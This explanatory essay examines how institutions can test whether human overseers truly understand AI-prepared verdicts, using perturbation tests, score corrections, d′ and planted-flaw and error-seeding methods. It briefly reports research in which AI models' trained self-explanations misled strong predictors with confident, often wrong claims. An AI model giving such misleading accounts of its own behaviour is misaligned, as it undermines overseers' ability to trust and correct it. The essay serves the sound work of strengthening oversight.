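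Verdicts often come with long written assessments, which no one could predict word for word. In *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (May 2025), Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues got around this by splitting each explanation into small claims, such as "the summary should mention the key event", and having people check whether each claim held in the AI's output for an altered input. For news summaries, 81 to 89% of the claims held, compared with only 51 to 59% for medical suggestions. These figures measure how well the AI kept to its explanations, because people checked the claims without having to predict anything.

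The most awkward result for AI explanations comes from *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, August 2026). The researchers collected odd behaviours from AI systems and edited the prompts to test what caused them. For instance, in 26 of 30 attempts, a model misdescribed the range of numbers that a short program could produce. When the researchers renamed the program's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake once in 30 attempts. They then trained two AI systems on thousands of such findings to explain their own behaviour better, and gave the explanations to five other models that had to predict the effect of each edit.

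Before the training, the explanations did not help the predictors. Afterwards, they helped the weakest predictors and hurt the strongest. The strong predictors could already work out a good deal from the conversation, and the trained explanations misled them with confident, specific claims that were often wrong. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that Mayne and colleagues got a better result because their cases were tidy records with a yes-or-no answer. Karvonen and colleagues did not test whether people respond as the models did, but if they do, a confident AI text could help Paul and harm Marta.

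### Marking the explanation or the overseer

Nearly all of these studies use predictions, whether by a person or a model, to evaluate the explanation rather than the predictor. An institution that adopts the method unchanged will therefore evaluate the explanation instead of the overseer's understanding.

Suppose Marta predicts nine of ten variants correctly before she sees the AI's text, and nine afterwards. Paul gets five before and eight after. His uplift is 30 points and hers is zero, although she understands the trial better. Uplift helps the institution decide whether to give overseers the AI's text, but to decide who may sign, it needs the score itself. The first phase is still useful because it separates what overseers already understood from what they learned from the text. A lower score in the second phase would also show that the text misleads competent people.

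### Predicting the AI or judging the case

In all this research, the AI's own output is the answer key, whereas a regulator usually cares more about what the verdict should be.

Suppose again that the AI leaves patients with incomplete files out of the count, and that the clinic has lost one form for each of the twenty dropouts. Staff have confirmed by telephone that none of the twenty recovered, so the right verdict is still to reject the drug, at 50% against 45%. But the AI leaves out all twenty, gets 60% against 45%, and recommends approval.

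Unless Marta knows about the AI's habit, she answers "reject" to either question, so she is right about the case but wrong about the AI. Paul might answer "approve" to either because he thinks only patients who finish should count. He would then predict the AI correctly by making the same mistake.

A tester can avoid this confusion by asking the overseer both what the AI would decide about a variant and what the right decision is. An overseer who correctly answers that the AI would approve the drug and that the regulator should reject it has shown that they can tell when the AI is wrong. Someone who always gives the same answer to both questions has not shown this, however high their score on either. Skill at one question doesn't guarantee skill at the other, and in some experiments people who predicted an AI better did not catch more of its errors.

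Each question also needs its own answer key. The tester works out which verdict ought to follow by applying the approval rule, without using the AI. To find out what the AI would say, the tester has to run it on the altered file, preferably several times, because a language model can answer the same question differently on different runs. Mayne and colleagues calculated how well a predictor would do if it always knew a model's most likely answer. For one of the two models they examined, it would have achieved only 78% of the possible improvement over predicting without explanations. No overseer could do better than that, so the pass mark would have to allow for this limit.

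Researchers have had trouble separating the two kinds of knowledge. In their June comparison, Hong and Roth gave the predictor one system's reasoning and asked it to predict a different system's answers. Reasoning from Meta's Llama model raised the match with Llama's own answers by 24 points, and with the other systems' answers by an average of 18. Most of what the predictor learned from the reasoning was therefore about the passage and the question, which were the same for all the systems. Mayne and colleagues similarly found that an explanation from an unrelated model that had given the same answer was nearly as useful as the model's own. This is a problem for researchers who want to know whether an AI describes its own reasoning honestly, but less so for an institution, whose overseers mostly need information about the case.

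### How to pass without understanding

The easiest strategy is to predict that the verdict will never change. Most facts in a file don't decide the verdict, so a tester who alters facts at random will mostly write variants that don't change it. If the verdict stays the same in eight of ten variants, Paul scores 80% by answering "still reject" every time, without reading any of them.

Many participants in Hong and Roth's January study used this strategy, predicting that the AI would repeat its first answer. When the altered question was close to the original, this worked so well that the explanation could add little. The language models in the study also tended to predict the original answer. Explanations usually weakened that tendency, and did so more when the AI's first answer was wrong, which is when repeating it does the most harm.

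A predictor can also score well by using prior knowledge. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict how other AI systems would classify texts such as film reviews and short biographies. Given only a description of the task and the category names, without explanations or examples of the AI's answers, the predictors matched those answers more than 70% of the time on several sets of texts. They apparently classified the texts themselves. Telling them to imitate the AI generally made their scores slightly worse.

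Poché and colleagues included equal numbers of texts that the AI classified correctly and incorrectly, so a predictor that always gave the correct category would score 50%. To reach 70%, it had to give the same wrong answer as the AI on at least 40% of the AI's mistakes. The predictors therefore shared many of the AI's errors as well as its knowledge.

Whether prior knowledge produces a false pass depends on what the institution wants to know. A statistician might get every variant of the drug trial right without opening the AI's text. She deserves to pass if the institution wants to know whether she can judge the case. But her score doesn't show whether she checked the AI's argument, because she could have done equally well had the argument been nonsense. Cruder prior knowledge can also help. Paul may have heard that the regulator rejects nearly every drug with many dropouts, and he could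 answer accordingly.

The third shortcut relies on a surface cue, a feature that correlates with the right answer in the test questions but doesn't explain it. Once a colleague has told Paul that "six or more recovered dropouts means approve", he'll be right about every variant that changes only that number. The tester can catch him by also changing the control group's result. If six dropouts recover and so does one more person in the control group, the drug group reaches 55% but the control group rises to 45.8%. The gain is 9.2 points and the right verdict is "reject", but Paul would answer "approve" if he followed his rule. Drawing the questions at random from a pool too large to memorise doesn't help if the same cue works for the whole pool.

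Questions can also give away their answers. Some researchers replace the names of categories with labels such as "Class 1" so that predictors can't rely on what they already know. Poché and colleagues then tried an "explanation" that only named the category behind each label. It beat every genuine method of explanation they compared it with, because it undid the relabeling. A tester of overseers can make a similar mistake by writing exact figures into the variants that flip the verdict and vague ones into the rest. An alert overseer would notice the pattern and could use it to predict the verdict without thinking about trials.

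### Correcting the score

A simple adjustment removes the credit for saying that nothing changes. The base rate is the score that someone would get by always giving the most common answer. The corrected score is

(score − base rate) ÷ (1 − base rate)

The numerator is the overseer's improvement over the lazy strategy, and the denominator is the largest improvement possible. When eight of ten variants leave the verdict unchanged, the base rate is 0.8. An overseer who gets nine right then has a corrected score of (0.9 − 0.8) ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 0.5, or half of the possible improvement. Paul's 80% becomes zero, and anyone who does worse gets a negative score.

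Mayne and colleagues use the same formula to compare explanations, but replace the base rate with the accuracy without the explanation. By that measure, the explanations they tested produced 11 to 37% of the possible improvement. The right starting point again depends on what the tester is marking. Subtracting the first-phase score isolates the effect of the text but, unlike subtracting the base rate, would remove Marta's credit for what she already knew.

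The correction doesn't make a ten-question test reliable. If Paul picks one variant at random to call a flip and says "no change" to the other nine, he has a one-in-five chance of hitting one of the two real flips and scoring nine out of ten, or 0.5 after correction. Otherwise he scores seven.

It is better to build a balanced set, in which half of the variants change the verdict and half don't. Saying "no change" every time then earns 50%, and so does saying "change" every time. The same raw score also means more:

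| Right answers out of ten | Corrected score if 2 of 10 variants flip | Corrected score if 5 of 10 flip |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 9 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 |

Karvonen and colleagues' results show why a test should balance cases where the answer changes with cases where it doesn't. In part of their study, they planted a hint in a prompt and asked a model whether removing it would change its answer. Before training, the smaller of their two models almost always said yes. The larger almost always said no when the hint was a user's opinion on a moral dispute. The correct response was yes in half the cases and no in the other half, so both models scored about 50% on those disputes. If the hints had rarely mattered, the larger model would have appeared to predict its own behaviour very well.

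The tester also has to balance surface cues, because an overseer who relies on one can still score well when only flips and non-flips are balanced. Of the variants in which six or more dropouts recover, half should lead to approval and half to rejection, with other changes to the case determining the verdict. Paul's rule then scores 50% on those variants. The tester shouldn't announce how many variants flip, because an overseer who knows that exactly five of ten flip, and is sure which five, can infer that the rest don't. The tester can vary the number from one test to the next and correct each score for that test's base rate.

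When a test asks what the AI would say, Poché and colleagues recommend including more cases that the AI gets wrong than a random sample would contain. If the AI is wrong on half of the variants, someone who knows only the right verdicts scores 50%, and scoring higher requires some knowledge of how this AI goes wrong. The same set is also useful for questions about what the verdict should be, because anyone who just repeats the AI's likely answer will get half of them wrong.

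A balanced test, in which half the changes flip the verdict, doesn't resemble daily work, where most new information leaves a verdict unchanged. An overseer who expects a flip half the time may start to see flips that aren't there. A score on such a test shows whether the overseer can tell changes that flip the verdict from changes that don't, but not how many real flips they would miss in a year.

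A two-way answer also discards information. In *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems*, Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues (2025) had 86 people predict a game-playing AI's next move on a 36-square board. They argue that marking these predictions right or wrong hides differences between people, since everybody gets the easy moves and almost nobody gets the hard ones. They gave partial credit based on the AI's ranking of the possible moves, so choosing the move it ranked second earned more than choosing the one it ranked last.

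The regulator could do something similar by asking for the size of the gain as well as the verdict. If six dropouts recover, Paul has an even chance of guessing "approve", but he is unlikely to guess "exactly 10 points". Asking for the figure also helps overseers who understand the case but slip up. Marta might work out a gain of 10 points and then reject the drug because she remembers the rule as "more than 10" instead of "at least 10". If the regulator marked only her verdict, she would fail, just like someone who ignored the dropouts. The regulator should base partial credit on its own calculation, because using an AI's ranking of the options would reward Paul for sharing the AI's mistakes.

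Even in a well-built perturbation test, the tester tells the overseer which fact has changed, so the overseer knows where to look. On the job, an overseer who receives an AI-prepared verdict with a wrong number in it isn't told which number is wrong.

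## What does catching a planted flaw show?

In a planted-flaw test, the overseer has to find the flaws. The tester takes a batch of sound verdicts, inserts an error into some, and gives the overseer the whole batch with the case files. For each verdict, the overseer has to say whether the argument holds and, if it doesn't, what is wrong with it.

Some flaws are too easy to be useful. If the tester writes that 60 of 120 is 55%, Paul can find the error with a calculator. A better flaw for the drug trial survives the calculator:

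"Of all 100 people assigned to the drug, 60 recovered (60%). Of the 120 controls, 54 recovered (45%). The gain is 15 points and the rule requires 10, so the regulator should approve the drug."

Every calculation here is right, but the words "everyone assigned" are wrong because the 100 patients are only those who finished. To catch the error, an overseer has to know which patients the approval rule covers and check that the number matches them.

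### Sensing, locating and explaining

Suppose three overseers refuse to sign this verdict. Paul writes that a 15-point gain looks too good. A colleague underlines "60 of 100" and notes that the file lists 120 patients. Marta underlines the same words and adds that the missing 20 all failed to recover, so the true gain is 5 points and the regulator should reject the drug. Paul has sensed that something is wrong, the colleague has located the flaw, and Marta has also explained why it matters.

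All three stopped a bad approval, but not all of them would do so next time. Paul could just as easily feel uneasy about a drug that really does have a 15-point gain. The colleague might take the mismatch for a wording error and change "everyone assigned" to "everyone who finished", which would make the sentence true but leave the wrong verdict unchanged.

In *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022) scored finding an error separately from explaining it. They recruited 65 people who knew strategy games but had never taken a course in AI, and had them watch an AI player lose a game and look for errors in a diagram of its reasoning. The ten errors came from the AI's own mistakes, some of which the researchers had exaggerated. In one, the AI expected a building to produce two fighters in a round when it could produce only one. Participants could earn one point for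 marking the right place and another for describing the error, with half a point for a partial description.

About half of the participants followed a review routine that asked them what the AI had done, why, and what they would change. They found 23% of the errors on average, compared with 8% for the others. They reported about twice as many problems, and a larger share of their reports were correct (18% against 12%), so they weren't just reporting more. Even with the routine, people who knew this kind of game missed most of the errors, which is a reason to try a planted-flaw test on competent people before choosing a pass mark.

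Overseers can reject flawed arguments much more often than they can identify what is wrong with them. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) collected long answers to hard questions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, an invented language, and had experts check them and mark the errors. The researchers then asked judges, most of them AI models, whether each answer was flawed and, if so, how. GPT-4o rejected 75% of the flawed answers to graduate-level science questions, but identified the known error in 41%.

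Human judges showed a similar gap. Programmers judging arguments about whether a piece of code solved a problem rejected 92% of the wrong arguments, but their account of what was wrong matched the reference expert's in only 60%.

Some of that gap comes from the marking, because an argument can contain several errors and two people can describe the same error differently. Even when the researchers gave an AI model both the sound and the flawed version of each science answer, it named the same first error as the answer key only 74% of the time. The drug verdict has this ambiguity too. An overseer could mark either the number 100 or the words "everyone assigned", and the tester should accept both.

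### Counting false alarms

An overseer who rejects everything will catch every planted flaw, so the number of flaws caught means little until the tester also counts how often the overseer rejects sound verdicts. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, provides a way to combine the two. The hit rate is the share of flawed arguments that the overseer flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound arguments that the overseer flags. The measure of how well someone tells the two apart is called d′, or d-prime:

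d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The z-score of a percentage is the point on a standard bell curve with that percentage of the area under the curve to its left. The z-score is 0 for 50%, 0.84 for 80%, and −0.84 for 20%. Someone who flags flawed and sound arguments at the same rate has a d′ of zero, whether they flag a tenth of them or nearly all.

Suppose a test contains twenty flawed verdicts and twenty sound ones. Marta and Paul each flag sixteen of the flawed verdicts, but Marta flags four of the sound ones and Paul flags twelve.

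| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | z-scores | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marta | 80% | 20% | 0.84 and −0.84 | 1.7 |
| Paul | 80% | 60% | 0.84 and 0.25 | 0.6 |

Marta and Paul would tie if a tester counted only the flaws they caught. If the AI gets 50 of a year's 1,000 verdicts wrong, each of them stops about 40 of the bad ones at these rates. But Marta also sends back 190 sound verdicts, and Paul sends back 570.

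The z-score of 100% is infinite, so testers commonly count twenty hits out of twenty as nineteen and a half. With so few verdicts, d′ is also a rough estimate, and two or three lucky guesses can change it a lot.

The same two rates show how readily someone flags an argument. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, give the usual formula for this threshold, which researchers call the criterion:

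c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Marta's criterion is 0, and Paul's is about −0.55. A negative criterion means the overseer flags arguments on little evidence, and a positive one means the overseer needs a lot. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a paper on AI systems that check other AI systems, argues for keeping the two measures apart because a judge can become more accurate either by seeing the difference better or merely by growing more suspicious.

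Recchia and colleagues' results include a real pair much like Marta and Paul. On the science questions, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each rejected 96% of the flawed answers, but o3-mini rejected 45% of the sound answers and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rejected 62%. By the formula above, their d′ scores are about 1.9 and 1.4. Both models are old now, but the arithmetic is the same for any judge.

Benk and Miller's own experiment shows that measuring accuracy can miss a change of threshold. They asked 290 people whether sets of 16 words contained a given theme. Some worked alone and others had help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. The help made no significant difference to accuracy or to d′, but people who saw the AI's recommendation needed less evidence to say the theme was there. People who knew more about the task had a higher d′, but their threshold shifted too.

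The study tested members of the public on word puzzles, which are very different from drug regulation. But if a recommendation affects overseers in the same way, Marta might catch more flaws in a test that hides the AI's recommendation than she does at her desk, where she sees "approve" at the top of the page. So the tester should present the verdicts as overseers normally see them.

A low or high threshold isn't always a fault. According to *Beyond AI advice* (2026), when an AI is more accurate than the person it advises, the person does better by leaning towards accepting its advice. An institution might also want its overseers to flag readily when a drug could kill people and less readily when a decision is low-stakes and reversible. A test of understanding should therefore use d′ to decide who passes. The institution can use the criterion to tell overseers when they flag too much or too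 little for the job.

### Experts who notice and don't act

Dong, Lin and Lee ran a planted-error test in a setting close to sign-off. Their *EduPanel* (2026) describes an AI system that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on qualities such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve people with teaching experience first scored twelve videos on their own. They then saw the AI's scores and reasons, rated how far they agreed with each score, and could change their own scores. The researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with ones at least two points away, and 26 of these planted errors were clear enough to count. They warned participants that the assistant could be wrong, but didn't tell them that anyone had altered its scores.

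If an agreement rating of 2 or lower out of 5 counts as catching an error, the experts caught 44% of the planted errors and raised false alarms on 10% of the scores the AI got about right. That gives a d′ of about 1.1 and a criterion of about 0.7, so they could tell good scores from bad to some extent but were reluctant to object. They caught 29% of the errors two points off and 55% of those four points off. The experts never had to say what was wrong with a score, so the study measured only whether they sensed an error.

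The experts rarely changed their own ratings afterwards, revising 21% where the AI's score was a planted error and 17% where it was about right. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a bad score without changing their own. The experts had already settled on their own scores, so keeping them was often the right response to a bad AI score.

At sign-off, the AI's draft stands unless the overseer intervenes. If Paul doubts the "60 of 100" but signs anyway, he has approved a drug that should have failed. A planted-flaw test should therefore record what the overseer decided as well as what they doubted.

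### Hunting for mutations

The most detailed recent evidence comes from programming. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) gave 35 students, academics and professional developers three small Java programming tasks, such as calculating an invoice. Each participant wrote one program alone, wrote another with an AI chatbot, and only read the description of the third task. Both programs had to pass the researchers' tests before the experiment continued.

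The researchers then made small changes, called mutations, to each program, such as turning a plus into a minus, reversing a condition or shifting a number by one. The altered programs still compiled, so participants couldn't rely on the computer to point out the errors. Each program that a participant had produced contained four mutations and the unseen one contained five, to stop people from searching until they reached an expected number. Participants had to find the mutations without any other resources.

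| | Self-written | AI-assisted | Unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of mutations found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Adjusted time per mutation found | 32.5 seconds | 41.6 seconds | 87.2 seconds |
| Wrong markings | 3 of 127 | 4 of 116 | 17 of 134 |
| Finds that participants credited to memory | 59.3% | 34.3% | Not reported |

The adjusted times come from a statistical model that accounts for task differences, task order and participants' experience. The gap between AI-assisted and unseen code was large, but the gap between self-written and AI-assisted code was only just statistically significant (p = 0.043), so another group of 35 people might not show it.

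One sentence in the paper reverses the main comparison. Oertel and colleagues write that participants took "268% longer" to find a mutation in self-written code than in unseen code. Their figures show that unseen code took about 2.7 times as long (87.2 ÷ 32.5), or 168% longer.

About one in eight markings in unfamiliar code was wrong, compared with one in thirty or forty in code that participants had produced themselves. This suggests that people guessed more when searching unfamiliar code. These figures aren't false-alarm rates, because they are shares of everything participants marked, not of all the sound places they could have marked.

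An overseer who receives a finished verdict has neither written it nor worked on it with the AI, so the unseen code best matches the overseer's position. Participants missed a third of the errors in the unseen programs, which were short enough to read in a few minutes. They did better on code they had produced with the chatbot, perhaps because writing the requests and checking the replies taught them something about it. Participants who relied more on the chatbot's code and pasted more of the task description into their requests were slower to find mutations.

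Oertel and colleagues question whether finding mutations measures understanding or memory. People who had written a program themselves said that they found most of the mutations by remembering the original. Multiplying the averages gives a rough estimate that participants found 36% of all the mutations by means other than memory in self-written code, and 53% in AI-assisted code. Memory could therefore account for the whole advantage of self-written code. The lower figure doesn't mean that participants reasoned worse about their own programs, since they didn't need to work out lines they remembered.

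Before the hunt, 33 of the participants rated their understanding of the two programs they had produced. Eighteen gave both the same rating, twelve rated their own code higher, and three rated the AI-assisted code higher. This adds only weak evidence that people can't tell when they understand less, because the scale stopped at 5. Twenty-four people had already given their own code a 5, so many of them had no room to record a difference. The ratings were still informative, since each extra point went with about 20% less time per mutation.

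### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

In the flawed drug verdict, the error changes the outcome, so an overseer could catch it by working out the right verdict and comparing. Other flaws leave the outcome intact. Suppose the AI's argument reads like this:

"Of the 120 patients assigned to the drug, 60 recovered, which is 50%. Dropouts always count as failures, whatever happened to them. The controls' rate is 45%, so the gain is 5 points and the regulator should reject the drug."

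The figures and the verdict are correct, but the second sentence is wrong. The twenty dropouts count as failures only because none of them recovered. The error is plausible, since researchers do sometimes count patients as failures when nobody knows what happened to them. When the trial's staff learn that six dropouts recovered, anyone who accepted this argument will still count 60 recoveries and reject a drug that now passes.

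An overseer who checks only the verdict will never notice flawed reasoning behind a correct one. Recchia and colleagues' programming data suggest that such flaws are common and hard to catch. They had GPT-4 write arguments about whether programs worked, and programmers found problems in 323 of the 648 arguments that reached the right conclusion. For flawed arguments that correctly judged a program but misidentified its errors, programmers' descriptions of the flaws matched the reference in only 26% of cases, compared with 60% for wrong arguments in general.

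The figure is low partly because experts disagreed about what counted as the main problem. But when the researchers read through common failures, they found that both people and AI models often missed subtle errors in arguments whose conclusions were right. Agreeing with a conclusion may make readers check the argument less carefully.

A planted-flaw test should therefore include some verdicts that are right for a wrong reason, and it should ask about the verdict and the argument separately. Marta would approve the rejection and flag the sentence about dropouts. If the form had only one box, she would have to reject a correct verdict or let a bad argument through, and the tester couldn't tell what she had noticed.

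### Catching flaws without understanding them

The mutation experiment shows that people can catch a flaw by remembering the original text. If Paul read the sound verdict last week and the tester then changes 120 to 100, he may notice only that a number looks different. The tester can avoid this by planting flaws in verdicts that the overseer hasn't seen before.

General suspicion is easy to fake. Paul could write "I have concerns about the patient numbers" on every drug verdict, and since many flaws in such verdicts involve patient numbers, a lenient examiner might credit him with locating them. If the test includes sound verdicts, his d′ falls to zero because he objects to those just as often. He would also have little to say if asked how the problem affects the verdict.

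An overseer can use a checklist to catch a planted flaw without understanding why it is a flaw. Suppose Paul learns to compare every denominator with the number of patients assigned. He will catch the flaw in the drug verdict each time. This is a good habit in daily work, but catching the flaw this way is weak evidence of understanding, because he will miss the error in the sentence about dropouts always counting as failures, which has no wrong denominator.

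The tester can tell Paul's checklist from Marta's understanding by including sound verdicts that break the checklist's rule. A verdict might correctly add that 60 of the 100 patients who finished the course recovered, and that this figure doesn't decide the case. Paul would flag the 100 because of his rule, while Marta would see that the sentence describes those patients accurately and that nothing in the argument depends on it.

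The way the tester inserts a flaw can also give it away. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), a language model wrote contradictions into research papers to test AI reviewers. Human raters read 50 of the contradictions and judged that 34% did not fit smoothly with the surrounding sentences, although only 8% sounded obviously AI-generated. An overseer might therefore flag a flaw because it reads awkwardly, without following the argument. To prevent this, the tester can also reword a sentence in each sound verdict without changing its meaning, so that awkward wording no longer signals an error.

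Deleting something leaves less to notice. The tester could remove the sentence saying that twenty patients dropped out, so the overseer has to realise that something is missing. Omissions also seem hard for AI systems to catch. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in psychology papers, and the seven that no AI system caught were all omissions.

### Missing flaws despite understanding them

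Someone who understands trials well can still miss a wrong number. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists several things that stop overseers from noticing signs of trouble, including badly designed screens, too little time, and lapses of attention or motivation. Paul misses the flaw in the drug verdict because he doesn't know which patients the rule covers, while Marta may miss it because it is the fortieth file of the day, but the score sheet would record both misses the same way.

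A tester can separate poor understanding from inattention by showing Marta the flawed sentence afterwards and asking whether it is right. If she immediately says the number should be 120, she understands the point but failed to notice the error. If Paul still sees nothing wrong, the problem isn't his attention. The miss still counts, since an institution also needs overseers who notice errors, but the follow-up answer shows whether to offer them training or a shorter day. Comparing scores from the start and end of a shift would also help.

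Time limits cause a similar problem. In the mutation experiment, participants spent about four minutes on each short piece of unseen code, twice as long as on code they had written. A two-minute limit would mostly have measured who already knew the code. Participants with more years of professional experience also searched slightly more slowly, after adjusting for self-rated skill. With 35 people that may be chance, but it is a reason not to treat speed as a sign of understanding. To learn how overseers perform under the time pressure of the job, the institution can repeat the test with the usual limit and compare the scores.

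An overseer's knowledge can lower her score. Marta is so used to dividing by everyone assigned that she may read "everyone assigned" and assume the number beside it is 120. She may also object to a verdict that the tester considers sound, for example because it doesn't say why the twenty patients left. Under the answer key, her objection would count as a false alarm and lower her d′, even though it is a good one. The tester should read the reasons overseers give for their false alarms before counting them, because some will point to real flaws that nobody planted.

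## Do planted flaws resemble the errors that matter?

A planted-flaw test shows how well an overseer finds flaws that a tester thought of, but the institution needs to know how well the overseer would find the AI's own errors. Software engineers faced the same problem in the 1970s, when they began inserting bugs into programs to estimate how many real bugs remained undetected.

### Estimating the flaws that nobody found

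Their technique, called error seeding, borrows from wildlife surveys. To estimate how many fish live in a lake, a biologist catches some, tags them, puts them back and later makes a second catch. If a fifth of the second catch have tags, the tagged fish are probably about a fifth of all the fish in the lake. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors*, a 1977 report for the US Air Force, credits H. D. Mills with the idea of adding known bugs to a program in the same way. For verdicts, the estimate is

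real flaws in total ≈ real flaws found × flaws planted ÷ planted flaws found

Suppose a tester plants 10 flaws in a batch of AI-prepared verdicts. Marta finds 8 of them, along with 4 real flaws. The estimated total is 4 × 10 ÷ 8 = 5 real flaws, so she has probably missed one.

That is right only if Marta finds real flaws as easily as planted ones. If she catches 80% of the planted flaws but only 40% of the real ones, the 4 real flaws she found are out of 10, and she missed 6.

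| Marta's catch rate on real flaws | Real flaws in total | Real flaws she missed |
|---|---|---|
| 80%, the same as on planted flaws | 5 | 1 |
| 40% | 10 | 6 |
| 20% | 20 | 16 |

Her results look the same in every row, so the tester can't use them to work out which row is true.

Small numbers add further error to the estimate. In the 1977 report's example, a program has 80 original bugs and 20 planted ones, and a programmer finds 25 bugs in total. The estimate of original bugs is 63 if six of those 25 are planted, 80 if five are, and 105 if four are.

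The report also describes a version that needs no planting. Two people check the same work separately, and the tester counts how many flaws both found. If Marta finds 6 real flaws in a batch and a colleague finds 5, with 3 in common, the estimated total is 6 × 5 ÷ 3 = 10 flaws, of which they have found 8. But flaws that are hard for Marta to see are often hard for her colleague too, so they will tend to find the same easy flaws, and the estimate will leave out many of the hard ones.

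### Comparing planted bugs with real ones

Several teams have checked whether planted bugs behave like real ones. *An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique* describes an experiment with 17 programs that different people wrote to do the same job. The experimenters made 408 versions, each with one planted error, and measured how long each ran before it failed. Both the planted errors and the programs' own errors ranged from easy to very hard to find, so the experimenters judged the two kinds about equally difficult overall. However, errors of the same type were not equally hard to find, and planting an error occasionally corrected an existing one.

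The same accident could happen with a verdict. Suppose the AI divided by 100 when it should have divided by 120, and a tester who assumes the draft is sound changes the 100 to 120 to plant a flaw. The tester has corrected the error, and will mark Marta down for approving the argument.

Making flaws realistic by hand may not work either. *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?* (Andrews, Briand and Labiche, 2005) compared three kinds of bug in eight programs. One program, from the European Space Agency, came with 38 real bugs. The other seven contained bugs that ten people had written by hand, trying to be as realistic as possible. The third kind was mutations, the small automatic changes used in the experiment with Java programmers. Sets of automated tests detected mutations about as often as real bugs, but they detected the handwritten bugs less often. If the same is true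 of verdicts, a conscientious tester may write flaws that are too hard to find, and the test would then overestimate how much Marta misses. Only one of the eight programs had real bugs, though, so part of the difference may come from the programs.

*Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) is a larger study, covering 357 real bugs from five Java programs. For 73% of the bugs, tests that could detect the bug could also detect some of the mutations. For another 10%, this would have required new or stronger kinds of mutation, and the remaining 17% had no connection to mutations. Sets of tests that detected more mutations also tended to detect more real bugs, even after accounting for how much of the code the tests ran.

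Gay and Salahirad set a stricter standard in *How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults?* They counted a mutation as a close substitute for a real bug only if it made exactly the same tests fail for the same reasons. Of 32,002 mutations, 9.92% qualified, but 51% of the 144 real bugs had at least one close substitute. So random changes will seldom imitate a real bug well, even where a good imitation is possible.

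A planted flaw can also look like a real error without having the same effect. *Syntactic Versus Semantic Similarity of Artificial and Real Faults* compares tools that create artificial bugs and concludes that similar-looking code doesn't mean similar behaviour. Depending on the tool, the artificial bugs matched the behaviour of 9.76% to 76.44% of the real bugs in a standard collection. In the drug trial, changing the controls' 54 recoveries to 53 looks like a slip somebody might make, but the verdict stays "reject", whereas leaving out the dropouts changes it to "approve". A test full of wrong digits would mostly measure proofreading. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) raises a similar worry about standard mutations, which may include too many simple arithmetic and logical bugs and too few mistakes in a program's method.

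How much this matters depends on what the institution wants from the score. Ranking Marta above Paul requires only that people who find more planted flaws also find more real ones, and Just and colleagues' results support that for automated tests. Estimating how many bad drugs get past Marta requires that she catch planted and real flaws at the same rate, which is much harder to establish. Automated tests run a program and check the output, whereas overseers read an argument, so neither result can be applied to people without further evidence.

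### Errors inserted into manuscripts

Medical journals have tried the method on peer reviewers. In an experiment published in 1998, editors of the British Medical Journal (BMJ) added eight weaknesses to a paper that a journal had accepted and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two of the weaknesses.

Reviewers may have noticed more flaws than their low score suggests. In a letter published in Times Higher Education, one reviewer said he had told the journal that the paper was unpublishable, listed three fatal flaws, and offered to look more closely if the editors wanted more. A count of errors gives him three out of eight, although he reached the right decision and explained it. Testers can avoid this problem by planting only one flaw in each verdict or by asking overseers to list every flaw.

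Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, repeated the exercise on a larger scale. They sent 607 BMJ reviewers the same three papers over the course of the study, each with nine major and five minor errors in its methods. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. In all three, they caught biased randomisation most often, meaning that the researchers had not assigned patients to treatments fairly. The average therefore depends on which errors the editors chose, and the same reviewers would have scored much better if every planted error had been of that kind.

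Litvak faced this problem with the errors he planted in psychology papers. The AI systems caught nearly everything in his first set, so he made harder errors, partly by deleting text. He spread the errors evenly across categories because nobody knows how common each category is in real papers. He suggests estimating this from catch rates. If reviewers catch 10% of a type of error, he would estimate the true number at ten times what they found. As he notes, this fails for errors that nobody catches, because there is no catch rate to work from.

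### Rare flaws and expected tests

Airports have shown planted threats to their X-ray screeners for many years. Software called threat image projection adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. After the screener decides whether the bag is safe, the software reveals that the threat was fake. Airports use the software to measure screeners' performance and to make sure they see threats more often than they would from real smugglers alone.

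Frequency matters because people miss more of what they seldom see. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner reported in 2005 that volunteers searching cluttered pictures for a tool missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. A later study with newly trained American airport screeners also found more misses when threats were rare.

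A test that plants flaws in half of the verdicts will therefore probably overstate how well overseers catch errors at work, where the AI may be wrong once in twenty cases. If overseers behave like Wolfe's volunteers, they will also miss a larger share of the AI's errors as the AI improves, because errors will be rarer, though the total number they miss could still fall.

A more realistic test would scatter a few flaws through the overseer's ordinary work. But if Marta handles 1,000 verdicts a year and the tester plants flaws in 1% of them, she sees only ten. The difference between catching eight and catching six could easily be luck. The institution can combine results from several overseers to learn how the group performs, but it would need years to get a reliable score for any one of them.

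Planted items can also be recognisable. A projected knife may stick out beyond the edge of the bag. Screeners may also learn the pictures in the software's library, and can then score well from memory, like the programmers who remembered their own code.

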